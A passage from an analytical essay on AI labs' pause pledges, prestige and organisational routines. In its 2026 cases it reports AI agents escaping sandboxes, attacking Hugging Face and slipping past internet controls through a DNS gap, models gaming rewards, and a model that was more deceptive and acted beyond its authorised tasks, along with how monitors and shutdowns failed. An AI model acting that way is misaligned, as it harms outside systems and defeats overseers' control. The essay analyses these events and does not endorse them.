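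Amodei told Big Technology that he gets very angry when people call him a "doomer" who wants to slow things down. His father died in 2006 of an illness that became 95% curable within four years, so he has a reason to value faster progress apart from profit or fame. His anger also suggests that calling for restraint can lower a leader's standing, at least among people who use "doomer" as an insult.

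### The chatbot that Anthropic held back

In the summer of 2022, Anthropic, which had about 50 employees, finished training a chatbot called Claude. Amodei considered it far more powerful than anything he had seen. TIME reported that he knew a release could bring fame and fortune, but chose to continue safety tests because he worried about the consequences and wanted to avoid triggering a race. About three months later, OpenAI released ChatGPT and the race began anyway. Anthropic released Claude in March 2023.

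TIME estimated that the delay probably cost Anthropic billions of dollars. Amodei told the magazine in 2024, "I suspect it was the right thing to do", but added that it wasn't totally clear-cut.

Anthropic's decision to hold the chatbot back suggests that a lab will sometimes give up a chance to be first. It doesn't show whether the company would keep a pledge, because it had made no public pledge to hold the chatbot back. The company also gained some prestige, because many people concerned with AI safety saw the decision as a sign that it put safety above money and acclaim. This resembles the last row of the table, in which a lab is admired for pausing even though its rival doesn't pause.

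One reason to be wary of the story is that Amodei was explaining the decision two years later, when a reputation for caution was useful to Anthropic. Another is that such a small company might not have been able to serve nearly as many people as tried ChatGPT, so the fortune it gave up may have been smaller than it looks in hindsight.

### When the main rival drops out

Many scientists joined the Manhattan Project, which built the first atomic bombs, because they feared that Germany would get one first. By the end of 1944, Allied intelligence had evidence that Germany was nowhere near building a bomb. Germany surrendered in May 1945, but the project continued. Its scientists tested a bomb in July, and the United States dropped two on Japan in August.

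Joseph Rotblat, a Polish physicist, left the Manhattan Project at the end of 1944 after learning that the Germans had abandoned their effort to build a bomb. In an essay published in 1985, he recalled why his colleagues had stayed. The reason they gave most often was scientific curiosity, as they wanted to find out whether their calculations were right. Others thought the bomb would save American lives by ending the war with Japan. Some agreed that the work should stop but feared that leaving would harm their careers.

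In this case, the work continued after the original rival had stopped, which counts against the view that labs race only because they don't trust each other. In the worked example, only a high W relative to the danger would explain why the work continued.

But fame was only one possible reason for a high W. The United States was still at war with Japan, and Rotblat recalled the project's military head, General Leslie Groves, saying in 1944 that its real purpose was to subdue the Soviet Union. The government, not the scientists, decided whether the project would continue. Curiosity also differs from a wish to be first, because a curious physicist might have been satisfied to read about someone else's successful test. Rotblat published his account of his colleagues' reasons from memory, forty years after the events.

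Rotblat shared the Nobel Peace Prize in 1995, mainly for his later campaign against nuclear weapons. Refusal can bring historical recognition, but his came half a century after he refused, and few executives could count on it when deciding whether to pause.

### Would profit explain the same behaviour?

A sceptic could accept all of these stories and still leave prestige out of the model, because people often misunderstand or misreport their own motives. A company interested only in profit would also want to release first, hire famous researchers and beat Google. If W is 2 in the worked example, the lab makes the same choice whether the extra value comes from fame or sales.

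To tell whether a lab is seeking fame or profit, an analyst needs cases in which the two motives would lead it to act differently. A small example came in July 2025, when experimental models from OpenAI and Google DeepMind each solved five of the six problems in the International Mathematical Olympiad, a contest for school students. The organisers wanted AI companies to delay their announcements so that the students would get the attention. OpenAI announced its result two days before Google DeepMind. Hassabis wrote that his lab had respected the organisers' request, while OpenAI said it had been in touch with only one organiser, who asked it to wait until after the closing ceremony.

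Neither company was selling its model, so a two-day lead could have made little difference to revenue, though it let OpenAI claim the result first. But publicity can help a company recruit staff and raise money, so a sceptic could still argue that being first served OpenAI's business interests.

Labs' secrecy is a stronger reason to doubt that the wish to be first drives their decisions. Researchers who cared above all about scientific priority would publish their methods, but labs often keep commercially valuable methods secret. Profit probably better explains how labs handle most discoveries and releases. Prestige is more likely to matter when the options differ little commercially, or when one person can make the decision and will receive the credit.

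A remedy that works on the desire for money may not work on the desire for fame. Suppose that W is 2, half of it from money and half from fame, and that a lab promises to give away half of the money it wins, as in the scheme that Bova and colleagues studied. W falls only to 1.5, because the promise doesn't reduce the fame. At a 10% chance of disaster, racing alone is still worth 0.15, so the lab races even against a rival that is certain to pause. If W were all money, the same promise would reduce it to 1 and make a mutual pause possible.

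### How prestige changes the predictions

Prediction 1, that a lab drops an unenforced pledge once it would lose more by keeping it than by dropping it, still holds if missing out on fame counts as a loss. But an analyst who measures only money may get the timing wrong. A pledge could be most at risk just before a lab expects to make a breakthrough it could be the first to make, even if the market hasn't changed. The analyst has to estimate beforehand how much the lab values that fame, because inferring it afterwards from the lab's behaviour can make the prediction fit every case.

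Prediction 2, that high enough shared risk makes mutual pause self-sustaining, also still holds, but prestige makes the pause harder to reach. With W at 2, a 20% chance of disaster is enough for mutual pause to be an equilibrium. The required trust is then 60%, compared with 33% when W is 1.

The evidence is mixed for prediction 4, that followers race and leaders may pause. A leader that cares about rank loses something by letting the follower catch up, even if the follower then cooperates, so it will be less willing to slow down than Fudenberg and Koh's model predicts.

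Labs that are behind may have more to fear from losing. Hill and Stein found that after losing a race, scientists new to the field received 34% fewer citations to their later work, while veterans received 16% fewer. An established lab might likewise survive finishing second more easily than a new one.

Anthropic's 2022 decision to pause can count for or against prediction 4. The company was small, new and little known, which would make it a follower that paused. But it had a powerful chatbot before the public had seen ChatGPT, so it may have been a leader in technology. Before using the prediction, a forecaster needs to decide whether it refers to a lab's technology or its reputation, because the same lab can be a leader by one measure and a follower by the other.

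## How do routines, targets and incidents shape decisions to release or pause?

In the summer of 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic each stopped part of their work on new models without waiting for others to do the same. The worked example doesn't predict this, because even at a 10% chance of disaster, a lab that expects its rival to race does better by racing too. A possible explanation from organisation theory is that companies mostly follow routines and change course when something visibly goes wrong.

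### Settling for good enough

The decision-maker in a single-player model compares every option and picks the best. Herbert Simon, who studied how people in organisations make decisions, argued in *A Behavioral Model of Rational Choice* (1955) that people have neither the information nor the mental capacity to do this. Instead, they decide what would be good enough and take the first option that reaches that level. Someone selling a house, for example, might set a minimum price and take the first offer that meets it. If good offers come easily, she will raise her minimum, and if none come, she will lower it.

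In *A Behavioral Theory of the Firm* (1963), Richard Cyert and James March saw a firm as a coalition whose members never fully agree about its goals, and whose managers cope by attending to one goal at a time. If the factory wants steady production and the sales department wants to fill every unusual order, managers please the factory for a while and then the sales department, so nobody has to work out how many lost orders steady production is worth.

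Cyert and March also argued that managers avoid predicting an uncertain future when they can. They prefer rules for reacting to events, such as a standard mark-up when costs rise. Managers search for new options mainly when results fall short of a target, and they look first near the symptom of the problem and near what the company already does. If that fails, they search more widely. They stop once they find something that works well enough.

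Slack, meaning money, staff or time beyond what current operations need, lets a company pursue conflicting goals. A lab with plenty of slack can give its sales staff a new model and its safety staff more computing power without deciding which matters more.

### A target that moves with the rivals

The performance an organisation treats as good enough is its aspiration level. In Cyert and March's formula, the new level is a weighted average of the old level, the organisation's own latest result and the results of comparable organisations:

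new aspiration = a × old aspiration + b × own result + c × rivals' result, where a + b + c = 1.

Suppose a lab measures itself by a score for the quality of its models. Its old aspiration was 50, it has just scored 52, and its rivals have scored 60. If it weights these 0.5, 0.25 and 0.25, its new aspiration is 25 + 13 + 15 = 53. The lab beat its old aspiration but still counts itself as failing, because it fell short of the new one. If its rivals had also scored 52, the new aspiration would have been 51, and the lab would have counted the same score as a success.

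A joint pause could make this worse. If the scores stay at 52 and 60, the lab's aspiration rises to 54.5 in the next period and keeps climbing towards 56, so its shortfall grows even though neither score has changed. A rival with the same weights also ends up with an aspiration of 56, four points below its score. This gives some support to prediction 4, that followers race and leaders may pause, although neither lab is calculating its best strategy.

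Henrich Greve tested the idea in *Performance, Aspirations, and Risky Organizational Change* (1998), using American radio stations. A station that changes its format, say from country music to news, risks losing its current listeners. Greve found that stations were more likely to take that risk when their audience fell below its past level or that of comparable stations.

In a 2006 study of Japanese shipbuilders, Pino Audia and Greve found that small firms became less willing to expand when they performed badly, while large firms did not. A small firm may worry more about surviving than about catching up. On this evidence, a lab that is performing badly is more likely to take risks if it has large reserves than if it is nearly out of money.

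### How this differs from the single-player prediction

A lab can have an aspiration level for safety as well as for performance. "No serious incident" is an easy one to adopt because everyone can see whether the lab has met it.

In Cyert and March's theory, a lab is more likely to pause after a visible incident than after a forecast of risk. Even a convincing forecast that raises the estimated chance of disaster from 5% to 10% may change nothing until something goes wrong. In a single-player model, the same forecast can change the lab's choice immediately.

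Pauses should also end when the immediate problem looks fixed, whereas a rational player would restart when the remaining danger was low enough or when it no longer trusted its rival to hold back. Pauses should depend on slack too, because a lab with spare money, staff and computing power can stop some work without missing its other targets.

Five decisions by OpenAI and Anthropic give a rough test.

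| Decision | Trigger | What stopped | Length | Condition for restarting |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's "code red", December 2025 | Competition from Google | Several side projects, but not model training | Altman expected it to end by January | A stronger ChatGPT, with no published test |
| OpenAI's training pause, announced in August 2026 | Its agents' attack on Hugging Face | Reinforcement learning on the latest models meant for release | Two weeks, and longer for the largest run | Stronger isolation and monitoring |
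| OpenAI's wider pause, September 2026 | An agent reached an outside chatbot | Training, evaluation and tool use for its most capable models | At most 11 days | A repair, then further attempts to break out |
| GPT-6.1 Astra, September 2026 | Poor results in internal tests | The release of that version | Permanent | None, though later versions will reuse the base model |
| Anthropic's halts, July and August 2026 | Its models' access to real systems during tests | Some cyber evaluations and higher-risk training environments | Several weeks for most of the training | New monitoring, isolation and checks |

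### The code red

In early December 2025, Altman declared a "code red" in a memo to OpenAI's staff. Google had released Gemini 3 two weeks earlier, and it beat OpenAI's models on many tests. Altman told staff to concentrate on improving ChatGPT and put off work on advertising, on agents for shopping and health, and on a personal assistant called Pulse. (An agent is an AI system that carries out tasks by itself.)

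ChatGPT still had more users than Gemini, so OpenAI was failing only by comparison with its rival's progress, like the lab that scored 52. It released GPT-5.2 on 11 December. The *Wall Street Journal* reported that executives overruled some employees who wanted more time to improve the model. In January, OpenAI returned to advertising and announced that it would start testing ads, which looks like a company attending to its goals one at a time.

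A company that only maximised profit might have done the same, since a stronger competitor makes a better product more urgent, so the episode doesn't show which theory is right. It matters for pause pledges because OpenAI's managers responded to a commercial shortfall by taking staff and time from other projects and hurrying. If a safety incident had happened that month, the engineers needed to fix it might already have been working on ChatGPT.

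### The warning in May and the pause in July

OpenAI's response to its agents' escape in 2026 fits the prediction about visible incidents well. *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) reports that in late May an internal team saw an agent exchanging messages on an improvised board and reaching the internet without permission. On 4 July, the agents' activity crashed a server that supplied software to OpenAI's test environments. Security staff blocked one route the agents had used, removed exposed credentials and rebuilt the server. The company then restarted its cyber evaluations, which test how well a model can hack.

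By 8 July, agents had regained access to the internet. They then broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. OpenAI discovered the connection on 20 July.

The July repair is an example of a search that stays close to the symptom. Staff got the broken server running and resumed work. The leaders who handled the crash didn't know about the message board or understand its significance, although colleagues had seen signs of it in May. A single-player model can't represent this problem because it treats anything one part of the lab knows as known to the whole lab.

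After the attack, OpenAI paused reinforcement learning on its latest models meant for release. Reinforcement learning trains a model by rewarding it when it does a task well. Kahn (2026), in *OpenAI pauses training a second time after saying its AI agents escaped*, reports that the two-week pause began in late July. OpenAI announced it only on 18 August, in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026). A rival could not have responded by pausing at the same time, because the pause had ended before the public heard about it.

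OpenAI's disclosure of the attack also prompted Anthropic to check its own tests. Anthropic found three incidents in which its Claude models had gained access to real computer systems, and reported them on 30 July. It then halted cyber evaluations that could reach the internet, according to Axios' *Anthropic's models compromised real-world systems during testing* (2026). Anthropic wrote in *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) that it had also paused higher-risk reinforcement learning environments, the tasks and simulated settings in which a model trains, for several weeks.

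Anthropic's models had already broken into those systems before the company checked in July, so the danger existed before anyone looked for it. This fits the behavioural theory, but a rational player that had just learned of an unexpected failure would also have checked.

### Did the pauses end too soon?

OpenAI restarted its largest reinforcement learning run on 28 August, after putting new safety and security requirements in place, according to its *Path to Astra* (2026). On 20 September, an agent in another training run sent questions to a public chatbot, although it was supposed to have no internet access. It had found a gap in the controls on DNS, the system that translates web addresses into numerical ones. Kahn concluded that the August improvements had been insufficient.

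This time the pause was wider. OpenAI stopped the affected run and then decided to pause all other training, evaluation and tool use for its most capable models. It would restart after confirming the repair and testing its defences again by attacking them, according to Business Standard's *OpenAI pauses training of top AI models after agent bypasses internet curbs* (2026). OpenAI also decided never to resume training the model involved, even though the training had already penalised the behaviour.

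OpenAI also searched for weaknesses well beyond the part that had failed. After the July attack, it had kept some internet connections for tasks such as logging and authentication. In September it set agents to attack these services, and the agents found weaknesses in almost all of them, as Business Standard's *OpenAI resumes training AI, blocks internet access over security risks* reported. OpenAI then decided to train its most advanced models with no internet access until it judged its safeguards adequate. Cyert and March's theory allows for this wider search when a local repair has failed, but any sensible account of how engineers learn would also allow for it.

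OpenAI resumed training on 1 October, 11 days after the pause began, according to The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns*. That count starts on 20 September, the day of the escape, but OpenAI at first stopped only the affected run and decided on the wider pause later, so other work may have stopped for less time. In a pilot review earlier in the year, the evaluators METR and Redwood Research had found several other weaknesses in OpenAI's internal systems. OpenAI told them it had repaired all those that affected its production safeguards, but they had not verified this, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026).

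Anthropic's conditions were more varied. It restarted its internal cyber evaluations after adding a monitor that blocks escape attempts and moving the riskiest tests into stronger sandboxes (isolated computing environments). It restarted outside evaluations after asking its partners to follow new rules. By 31 August most reinforcement learning had resumed, but some environments still needed human review and others needed a better monitor.

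Most of these restart conditions were tasks that engineers could finish, and none depended on what a rival did or on an estimate of the chance of catastrophe. The behavioural theory predicts this pattern. It makes such pauses a poor guide to whether labs would keep a mutual pause, in which each lab has to keep waiting after its own repairs are done.

The timing of disclosure also matters. OpenAI disclosed on 23 October that it had resumed on 1 October. If a rival had agreed to stay at half speed for as long as OpenAI did, then in Fudenberg and Koh's model, 22 days of undetected full-speed work would have given OpenAI a lead equal to 11 days of such work. OpenAI had made no such agreement, so the delay broke no promise, but a mutual pause would need faster reporting.

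### Pauses that a lab could afford

Pausing was expensive, though neither company came close to stopping all work. OpenAI complained of "great cost and delays to frontier research" and estimated that its new monitoring used about 20% as much computing power as the work it monitored. Experts put the computing cost of investigating the attack at $4 million to $15 million, according to Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026). During the first pause, OpenAI continued other research and work on customer products.

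Anthropic had used its slack even more visibly in the spring. It moved about 150 product engineers to security, reliability and privacy, took some researchers off training, and stopped developing most new product features. A start-up with 50 employees couldn't have reassigned people on that scale. Each team had to meet strict criteria before returning to its old work, and most had done so by early summer.

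The labs in these cases used slack to act cautiously, but that doesn't show that labs without slack would have carried on. Both companies had ample resources, including more than $100 billion of cash at Anthropic, so the cases offer no comparison with a poorly resourced lab. A proper test would need a similar incident at a lab short of money or computing power.

### When a planned rule explains more

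OpenAI's decision to slow work on its new model, GPT-6 Astra, fits a single player following a plan better than a company that waits for an incident before acting. On 7 August, OpenAI said that internal tests could not rule out "critical" cyber capabilities. It slowed Astra's development as its Preparedness Framework required, according to Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026). OpenAI first published that framework in 2023, and Astra played no part in the Hugging Face attack.

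A model reaches the critical threshold if it can either find and exploit previously unknown flaws in many well-defended critical systems without human help, or plan and carry out new kinds of attack on well-defended targets from only a general goal. On 1 September, OpenAI concluded that Astra had reached this threshold. Among other things, the model had built an attack that broke out of a web browser and ran commands on the computer running it. OpenAI had decided years earlier that such results would require stronger protection.

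But the threshold didn't hold OpenAI back for long. OpenAI designated the model critical and declared its safeguards sufficient for release in the same announcement. It had written the threshold, run the tests and judged the safeguards itself. It had also said in August that it was rewriting the framework, as Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) reported. OpenAI flagged Astra 18 days after discovering the attack, so the incident may have made its staff quicker to say they couldn't rule out the danger.

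A threshold is also one of the rules that Cyert and March expected managers to use. Managers need only compare a test result with a limit set in advance, so they don't have to estimate the chance of disaster. So although the Astra case counts against the claim that labs act only after incidents, it doesn't prove that OpenAI weighed all the advantages and disadvantages.

Tests also led OpenAI to shelve GPT-6.1 Astra, the planned successor. *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns* (Rai, 2026) reported that OpenAI cancelled the model's October release because it acted beyond its authorised tasks and was more deceptive than its predecessor. The decision came days after the September escape of a different model, and in the same month as the industry leaders' calls to slow down.

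OpenAI's reasoning somewhat resembled the use of an aspiration level, because it judged GPT-6.1 Astra partly against an earlier model. Mint's *OpenAI pauses GPT-6.1 Astra release over safety concerns* reports that engineers had made GPT-6.1 less inclined to give up on difficult tasks and had to trade persistence against the risk of unauthorised actions. They may have pursued one goal and then found that they had set back another. The company will investigate the cause and reuse the same base model in later versions, according to Engadget's *OpenAI reportedly cancels GPT-6.1 Astra's release over deceptive behavior*, so it gave up the product but kept the research behind it. It could also still sell GPT-6 Astra.

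Anthropic took several precautions before its summer incidents. In February, it discarded three days of training on its Mythos Preview model after noticing signs that the model was gaming its rewards. In April, it froze changes to its training environments for about a month, because staff were creating them faster than they could check them and some runs had accidentally trained on the model's private reasoning. During the freeze, it found problems in more than 10% of the environments. Anthropic took these precautions after staff had seen failures, without needing a public scandal. It showed more foresight when it moved 150 engineers to security because it expected attacks to outgrow its defences.

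### Is it rational to wait for an incident?

A defender of the single-player model could reply that these labs changed their minds because incidents gave them new evidence, as a rational player should.

Suppose a lab thinks there is an 80% chance that advanced AI is fairly safe, with a 4% risk of disaster, and a 20% chance that it is dangerous, with a 20% risk. Its overall estimate of the risk is 7.2%, just below the 7.7% at which a mutual pause becomes possible in the worked example. Suppose also that the chance of a serious escape in a given year is 10% if AI is fairly safe and 50% if it is dangerous.

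If an escape happens, the lab should raise its probability that AI is dangerous from 20% to about 56%. If the year passes without one, it should lower that probability to about 6%. After an escape, its estimate of disaster rises to 12.9%, and it should pause if it is at least 56% sure that its rival will. A perfectly rational lab would therefore race before an escape and might pause after one.

The labs' own tests had also proved to be weak evidence, which strengthens the reply. Anthropic acknowledged that its pre-release audits had not led it to expect misalignment as severe as the summer's incidents revealed. It went beyond a quick repair, adding new tests and investigating the cause. In one experiment, researchers trained a model on 80 environments in which it could cheat, and in simulations the model tried to break out of its sandbox and attack other systems.

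A rational learner would still differ from the behavioural firm in what it did next. If an escape shows only that one server had a fault, repairing the server should bring the estimate back to 7.2%. If it shows that agents will look for a way round any barrier, the estimate should stay near 12.9% after the repair, and the case for a pause should remain. OpenAI's first pause ended after improvements to both security and training, so it doesn't clearly fit either description. The second escape suggests that OpenAI had been too confident in those improvements.

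Labs can also learn from incidents only if small accidents come before large ones. As Alchian's remark about survival or death implies, a lab that does not survive its first accident cannot learn from it. OpenAI had time to respond to the Hugging Face attack, which it called a "warning shot".

### Pledges in an organisation that runs on routines

Prediction 1, that a lab drops an unenforced pledge once keeping it is worse for the lab than dropping it, assumes that somebody keeps comparing the two. In the worked example, at a 10% chance of disaster and 70% trust in the rival, keeping the pledge is worth −0.63 and dropping it −0.57. A lab that was meeting its targets might never notice the difference, while one that had just fallen behind might drop the same pledge at 80% trust, when keeping it was still the better choice. A forecaster should therefore watch for missed targets and rivals' launches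 as well as changes in the payoffs of keeping or dropping the pledge. The code red is only suggestive evidence for this, because OpenAI had no pause pledge at stake.

The theory supports only half of prediction 5, which says that labs with the same external incentives behave alike whoever runs them. A new chief executive inherits the old monitoring systems, release schedules and targets, so changing the person at the top may change little for a while. But two labs in the same position can behave differently if they have different pasts. In the earlier example, a lab with an old aspiration of 40 would have a new one of 48 and be pleased with a score of 52, while the lab that started at 50 would be disappointed with the same score. OpenAI and Anthropic responded alike to their summer incidents, which favours the prediction, although Anthropic had spent the spring on problems of its own.

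The September escape is the most troubling case for prediction 6, that a lab keeps a pledge its leaders mean to keep. OpenAI's monitors raised an alert after 15 minutes, according to Mint. But the run didn't stop automatically as it should have, and staff were confused about whether it was supposed to. They stopped it by hand about two and a half hours after a reviewer had acknowledged the alert. Under a procedure OpenAI had described in August, staff should pause the activity behind its most serious alerts if they can't rule out a violation within 30 minutes. Even if this alert was less serious, the shutdown was late without any investor, director or engineer needing to oppose it.

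Anthropic had similar trouble with its training environments because reviewers sometimes dismissed correct warnings as false alarms. A pause across a whole lab would create more chances for such mistakes. If staff had to stop 50 separate pieces of work, and each independently had a 99% chance of stopping on time, the chance that all of them would stop on time would be about 60%. A rival that counted any late shutdown as a breach, and needed to be at least 75% confident that the lab would comply, would therefore race even if everyone at the lab wanted to pause.

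## Can evidence show whether a lab acts as one player or many?

A forecaster who believes in internal groups, missions, prestige and routines can explain almost anything a lab does after the fact. The forecaster can credit the safety staff if the lab pauses, the investors if it releases the model, and a compromise if it delays for three weeks. Explanations that fit almost any outcome don't help predict what the lab will do next.

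### Too many explanations

Political scientists made similar complaints about Allison's models of the Cuban missile crisis. Stephen Krasner argued in *Are Bureaucracies Important?* (1972) that Allison had underrated the president, who chooses department heads, decides whom to consult, and can overrule officials on anything he follows closely. Officials get their way mainly on matters he ignores, and his values determine what he ignores. Krasner also worried that Allison's approach let leaders blame the bureaucracy for their own failures.

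Jonathan Bendor and Thomas Hammond criticised the models' logic in *Rethinking Allison's Models* (1992). They thought Allison had made his rational actor too simple, and therefore too easy to outperform. A rational player can be uncertain, have several goals and anticipate its opponent's replies. They also objected that simple routines can produce complicated behaviour, as when a chess program makes moves its programmers didn't foresee. They thought the governmental-politics model, by contrast, included so many factors that nobody could work out what it predicted.

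Krasner's argument applies well to the decision to start a lab's largest training run, which no chief executive would ignore, but less well to an alert that reaches a night shift. A chief executive also has less control than a president in one respect, because staff can leave together for a rival, as most of OpenAI's staff threatened to do in 2023.

Bendor and Hammond's criticism counts against any comparison in which the two-choice worked example is the only single-player model. Fudenberg and Koh's model, in which firms watch each other and change speed, is a fairer test.

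But single-player models can be just as flexible if the analyst chooses the payoffs after seeing what the lab did. In the worked example with a 10% chance of disaster, a lab that is 80% sure its rival will keep its pledge keeps its own. It will drop the pledge if its trust falls to 70%, if the value of winning rises from 1 to 1.1, or if the harm from disaster falls from 12 to 11. An observer who sees only that the lab has started racing can't tell which of these changes happened, or whether the numbers changed because a different group inside the lab gained influence.

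Evidence can count against a vague account even when that account allows every outcome. Suppose one forecaster says that a divided lab is equally likely to pause, delay briefly or carry on. Another says that a lab interested only in profit has an 80% chance of carrying on and a 10% chance of each other outcome. If the lab carries on, the evidence favours the profit account by 2.4 to 1. If it pauses or delays briefly, the evidence favours the divided-lab account by 3.3 to 1.

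The remedy is to make the richer accounts more precise before the outcome is known. Bendor and Hammond wanted theorists to specify how many people decide, whether they share goals, and how rational and well informed they are. A forecaster studying a lab would also need to write down the longest pause each group would accept and which group would prevail if they disagreed.

### What would tell the accounts apart?

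The best evidence would be a change in who controls a lab while its market, rivals and dangers stay the same. If a new chief executive then dropped a pledge, the decision would be hard to explain without looking inside the lab. Such cases are rare. Control of OpenAI changed hands in November 2023, but for less than five days, and no decision about a pause was pending.

Comparing what a lab tells different audiences can also help, though it is easy to read too much into the differences. The blog Tech Trenches contrasts Amodei's November essay with a draft bill that Anthropic had promoted in Congress and that leaked in October. Amodei wrote that states should be free to go further than federal law in most areas, but the bill would have overridden state rules on risk disclosure, outside evaluation and incident reporting.

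The blogger trusts the bill more as a guide to what Anthropic wants. But the company's lobbyists may have wanted something different from what Amodei wanted, or the company may have changed its position after criticism. One of its policy staff had already said in October that it would revise the language about state laws. Dated drafts showing who asked for each version would help distinguish these possibilities.

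Tech Trenches also points out that Anthropic's warnings in 2026 repeatedly fell close to product launches or fundraising, but admits that this doesn't prove anyone timed them. Coincidences are easy to find at a company with so much news. With twelve evenly spaced launches and financing events a year, about half of all days would fall within a week of one. A pattern across many warnings would be stronger evidence of deliberate timing, provided the analyst had decided beforehand which events to count.

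Documents written before a decision are more useful than later ones because nobody could have fitted them to the result. In 2023, Anthropic promised to define its fourth safety level by the time it reached the third. Obsolete's *Anthropic is Quietly Backpedalling on its Safety Commitments* compared that promise with what the company did in May 2025, when it released a model under third-level protections without having published the detailed warning-sign tests it had promised for the fourth. Anthropic replied that a 2024 revision had replaced the old commitment. The documents show that the promise changed, but not whether investors, engineers or Amodei wanted the change.

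### The delay announced in November

Anthropic's delay of its next model shows how hard these tests are to apply. The prospectus of 26 October 2026 had already disclosed a delay of more than a month in pretraining a new model, the first stage of training. NDTV's *Anthropic Halts AI Training Over Security Concerns Ahead Of IPO* reports that Anthropic wanted to prevent the theft of its intellectual property and the model's weights, the numbers that determine how it behaves.

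Anthropic's October prospectus gave investors little reason to expect the company to slow down much by itself. thezvi read it as saying that Anthropic would let in outside evaluators even if other companies did not, but that the rest of its plan for pacing AI had to apply across the industry. He also concluded that Anthropic's core business plan was to use AI to build better AI, and that it expected to lose to rivals if this failed. The Indian Express' *$2 trillion valuation, catastrophic AI risks* reported that an earlier draft had called a "continuous and overlapping cadence" of new models necessary to stay competitive. Yet the October version also warned that new models might arrive too quickly for Anthropic to evaluate and safeguard them, according to CBS News' *Anthropic's IPO filing lists 93 pages of risks*.

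On 30 November, eleven days after the listing, Amodei announced that Anthropic would delay pretraining its next model from November to January, by at least six weeks. In an Associated Press report carried by WPXI, he said Anthropic would use the time to improve security and alignment, meaning how well a model's behaviour matches human intentions. He said he would extend the delay if he wasn't satisfied by January. He still considered it "both infeasible and undesirable" to stop or pause AI development.

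Tech Trenches infers that the prospectus and the essay describe the same delay. The inference is probably right, since six weeks is more than a month.

The 14-day wait that Amodei promised in the same essay applies to each new model that advances the frontier, according to *Anthropic CEO delays model training, urges AI guardrails* (Lotz, 2026). Researchers can keep using the previous model to develop its successors, so during the wait they lose only the additional help the new model would have given. If the new model made research 10% faster, 14 days without it would set progress back by a little over one day.

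Anthropic continued to sell its existing models and had released updates called Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2 on 9 November. But besides delaying pretraining, it had held back the general release of some newer models until it improved the filters that prevent misuse, and Amodei wrote of "costly delays" in Scripps News' *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety*.

Anthropic's product releases didn't contradict what Amodei had promised in September. Infobae's *El CEO de Anthropic escribió lo mismo que el investigador que renunció* (2026) points out that the only thing his essay that month committed Anthropic to do alone was let evaluators in. Dagens PS's *Anthropics prospekt innehåller både risker och krav på nya modeller* reports that when the company released Claude Opus 5.5 ten days later, it said its concern was future models that could fully automate AI research.

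### What outsiders could check

No public schedule had shown the original November date. Tech Trenches argues that outsiders also can't see when pretraining begins, and that Anthropic alone decides when its security and alignment work is good enough. The blogger still believes the company delayed something, because a false statement in a prospectus carries legal risk. That inference is reasonable for the delay but not for the 14-day wait, which appeared only in the essay. Anthropic has not said that anyone will check which jobs use a new model during those two weeks.

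Satellites can't settle the matter because a data centre training a new model looks the same from outside as one answering customers' questions, as *Who gets to set AI's speed?* in The New Indian Express observes. Before the listing, itbb asked in *The Trillion-Dollar Pause* who would keep the authority to slow work on Anthropic's next model, and whether anyone would notice if they used it. The evaluators now working inside the company might notice, if their access covers training schedules and they are free to publish what they find.

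The stock market's reaction can't replace that kind of check. Anthropic's shares rose by $14.57, or 15.9%, to $106.45 on the day of the essay. Admirers of the company might conclude that investors reward caution, but a cynic might say investors knew the delay would cost nothing.

Neither conclusion is safe. According to Tech Trenches, MSCI was adding the shares to its global stock indexes at the close of trading that day, so funds that copy those indexes had to buy. Traders who knew this could have bought earlier in the day. The shares had also fallen well below their opening price of $111.50, so part of the rise may have been a recovery. And if the prospectus had already disclosed the delay, investors had known about it for a month.

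The size of the rise is another reason for doubt. With Anthropic worth around $1.3 trillion, a 15.9% gain is roughly $200 billion, while six weeks of revenue at its third-quarter rate is about $8 billion. Even an investor who had feared losing all of that revenue, then learned that none was at risk, would have had no reason to raise the company's value by 25 times that amount.

### METR's measurement of Anthropic's pace

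METR's researchers had the best outside view of Anthropic's development before the delay. They examined internal data and interviewed staff from 12 August to 29 October, and reported on 5 November that Anthropic was improving its models' capabilities on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) gives METR's range as 1.3 to 3 times the earlier pace. METR attributed about 80% of the acceleration to Anthropic's use of AI, though it considered that figure very uncertain.

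Part of the evidence came from models the public hadn't seen, three of which Anthropic finished training between July and October, according to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*. With these included, scores on the company's own index of benchmarks had grown 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8). The index covers tasks that are easy to check, so it may exaggerate the improvement in less tidy work. METR also warned that the earlier period might have been unusually slow.

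A company can delay a model and still be moving much faster than it was a year ago. If Anthropic now makes as much progress in one year as it used to make in two, stopping everything for six weeks would reduce that year's progress to about 1.8 years' worth at the old pace. Even at the bottom of METR's range, a complete six-week stop would leave the company about 15% ahead of its old pace. The actual delay affects only one training run.

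METR's finding doesn't show that Amodei was insincere in September. Faster progress was one of his reasons for wanting a slowdown, and METR's study ended before the postponed training was due to begin. A company seeking profit would want to move faster, but so would one that believed the world would be safer if it stayed ahead.

Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR considered most informative. In a post reproduced in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish said the material was commercially sensitive and might have shown other developers how to go faster. The redactions therefore served both profit and safety, and an outsider can't tell whether either reason would have been enough alone.

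### One delay, five explanations

The table sets out what each account would have led a forecaster to expect, and how the facts of the November delay compare.

| Explanation | Expected conduct | Fact that fits | Fact that fits less well |
|---|---|---|---|
| Profit-seeking | Delay only where it is cheap or protects an asset | New products shipped, and the delay helped protect weights from theft | Anthropic held back some newer models |
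| Internal bargaining | A compromise that gives each group something | Safety work got time and staff while sales continued | No public evidence shows groups disagreeing about this delay |
| Mission | Accept a cost for safety even if rivals don't | The delay didn't depend on rivals | Anthropic wanted most of its plan to bind the whole industry |
| Prestige | Announce restraint early and prominently | Amodei announced it in a long public essay | The prospectus had apparently disclosed it first, as a risk |
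| Routine | Stop after a failure and restart when repairs are done | The delay followed the summer's incidents and was for specific improvements | Amodei said no specific incident prompted it |

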